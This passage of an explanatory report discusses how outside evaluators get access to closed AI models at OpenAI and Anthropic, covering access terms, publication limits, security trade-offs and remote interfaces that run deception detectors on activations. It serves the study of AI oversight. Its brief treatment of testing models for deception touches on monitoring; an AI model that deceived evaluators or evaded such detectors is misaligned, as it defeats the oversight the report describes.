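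| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts |

Goodfire is the only one tasked with analysing model internals. Its work may be the kind of white-box study of a closed model that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

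For the others, the stated access consists mostly of querying models and reading records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms, which don't mention logits, logprobs or activations. Transluce's staff may use some of their own tools on the models, and those tools could require such data. Otherwise, Transluce's privileged access is text-only, including hidden reasoning.

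For these questions, the model's reasoning text may well be more useful than the logprobs of its final answer. Someone who can read many reasoning texts can see where the texts diverge and what the model considered, provided the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research plans two reports after four months of work by a team of six. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

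Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing power.

Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Several researchers made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can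 ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

### Promised access and actual access

Announcements of this kind show what a company has promised, but not whether an evaluator waited an hour or three weeks for a checkpoint, or whether the company left something relevant off the list. "Access to model checkpoints" could mean a chat window, an interface that returns logprobs, or a copy of the weights on a company server, and an evaluator can do far more with some of these than with others.

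Reports by the evaluators are better evidence. METR's November assessment shows that its staff saw internal data and that Anthropic used its right to redact. Transluce has promised to publish a more systematic record of what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That record doesn't exist yet, because Transluce's pilot was due to start only in early December 2026.

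Even a careful evaluator can report only the refusals they know about, and they can't request the results of a worrying internal test if nobody tells them it exists. Casual conversations with employees are one of the few ways to learn of such tests, so Von Arx's complaint about approved lists matters more than it may seem.

### The case for restricting access

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, and someone who has them can run the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that access to activations and gradients also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and that logprobs can reveal its hidden dimension. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

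Evaluators are also targets for outside attackers. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole its key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes neither group saw sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

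Trade secrets can leak without theft when the same evaluators work inside competing companies. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff can't forget what they learned at one when they visit the other. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but few people are qualified to do the work.

Access also takes staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. A 20-day evaluation can delay a release, and if the company keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the results may be for a version that nobody will use. A legal duty to provide broad access would impose these burdens even where deeper access adds little. In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse overall than the best text-based ones, which gives companies some support for this objection.

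These arguments are much stronger for weights than for logprobs, and they are weakest for evaluators who already have broad access. OpenAI says its assessors may receive source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Someone who can read a model's source code can probably find its hidden size there, so hiding logprobs from that person would protect very little.

### Giving access without giving away the model

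Evaluators can study a model's insides without having a copy of the model. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer an interface that runs an evaluator's instructions and returns a limited result. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether activations reveal lying could upload a detector and a set of test questions. The server would run the model on the questions, apply the detector to its activations, and return only the detector's accuracy.

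The same idea could work for the merging methods described earlier. An evaluator would send several prompts and a weight for each. The server would merge the predictions at every token and return only the finished text, so the evaluator would not need logprobs or prefilling. For rare behaviours, the server could return the rounded probability of a sentence that the evaluator supplies.

Such an interface would still leak a little information, because a user with enough queries could estimate logprobs from the text. A negative weight would also make some rare tokens common enough to count. The company could limit the weights and the number of queries, and log both. These measures would probably be enough for a handful of approved evaluators under contract.

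A more basic difficulty is that the evaluator has to trust the server. The returned accuracy doesn't show that the company ran the detector on the right model, which is a version of the problem in the previous section. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove that it ran a certain computation without revealing the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor, could let the two sides run secret test questions on a secret model. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient or easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. For example, one current enclave system requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

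For now, companies mostly control evaluators' access through on-site work and contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI bring evaluators on site and give them company devices. Other industries also use reading rooms for sensitive documents, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise it for the auditors. The summary would protect secrets, but the auditors would need a way to check the system that wrote it.

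Working on company equipment also makes evaluators less independent. The company may be able to see which tests they run and in what order, and could learn what they suspect before they have finished.

### Researchers and users without an invitation

All these agreements cover only a small number of people whom the companies have approved. People outside these agreements did most of the research in the earlier sections, using open models or services that anyone could buy. When a company removes logprobs from its public interface, a doctoral student can't ask for them back as METR can.

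Outsiders who depend on the public service also work under its rate limits and filters, and they see a model only after release. The Code's Measure 3.5 covers evaluators who study a model after release, so it could help those who qualify. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research that follows established practice. This would make it safer for researchers to test a public model aggressively, but it wouldn't give them any more information from the model.

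Invited evaluators can't fully replace these outsiders, because few people can repeat their work. If OpenAI redacts part of Transluce's evidence, another laboratory can't rerun the analysis to check it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about Anthropic's programme, saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public scrutiny, and that it will keep supporting efforts to widen access for other researchers.

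Ordinary customers have even less access. A hospital that builds a service on a closed model can't send six people to work at the developer's offices for four months. It can test the answers it receives and read what the evaluators were allowed to publish about the model, which may have changed since.
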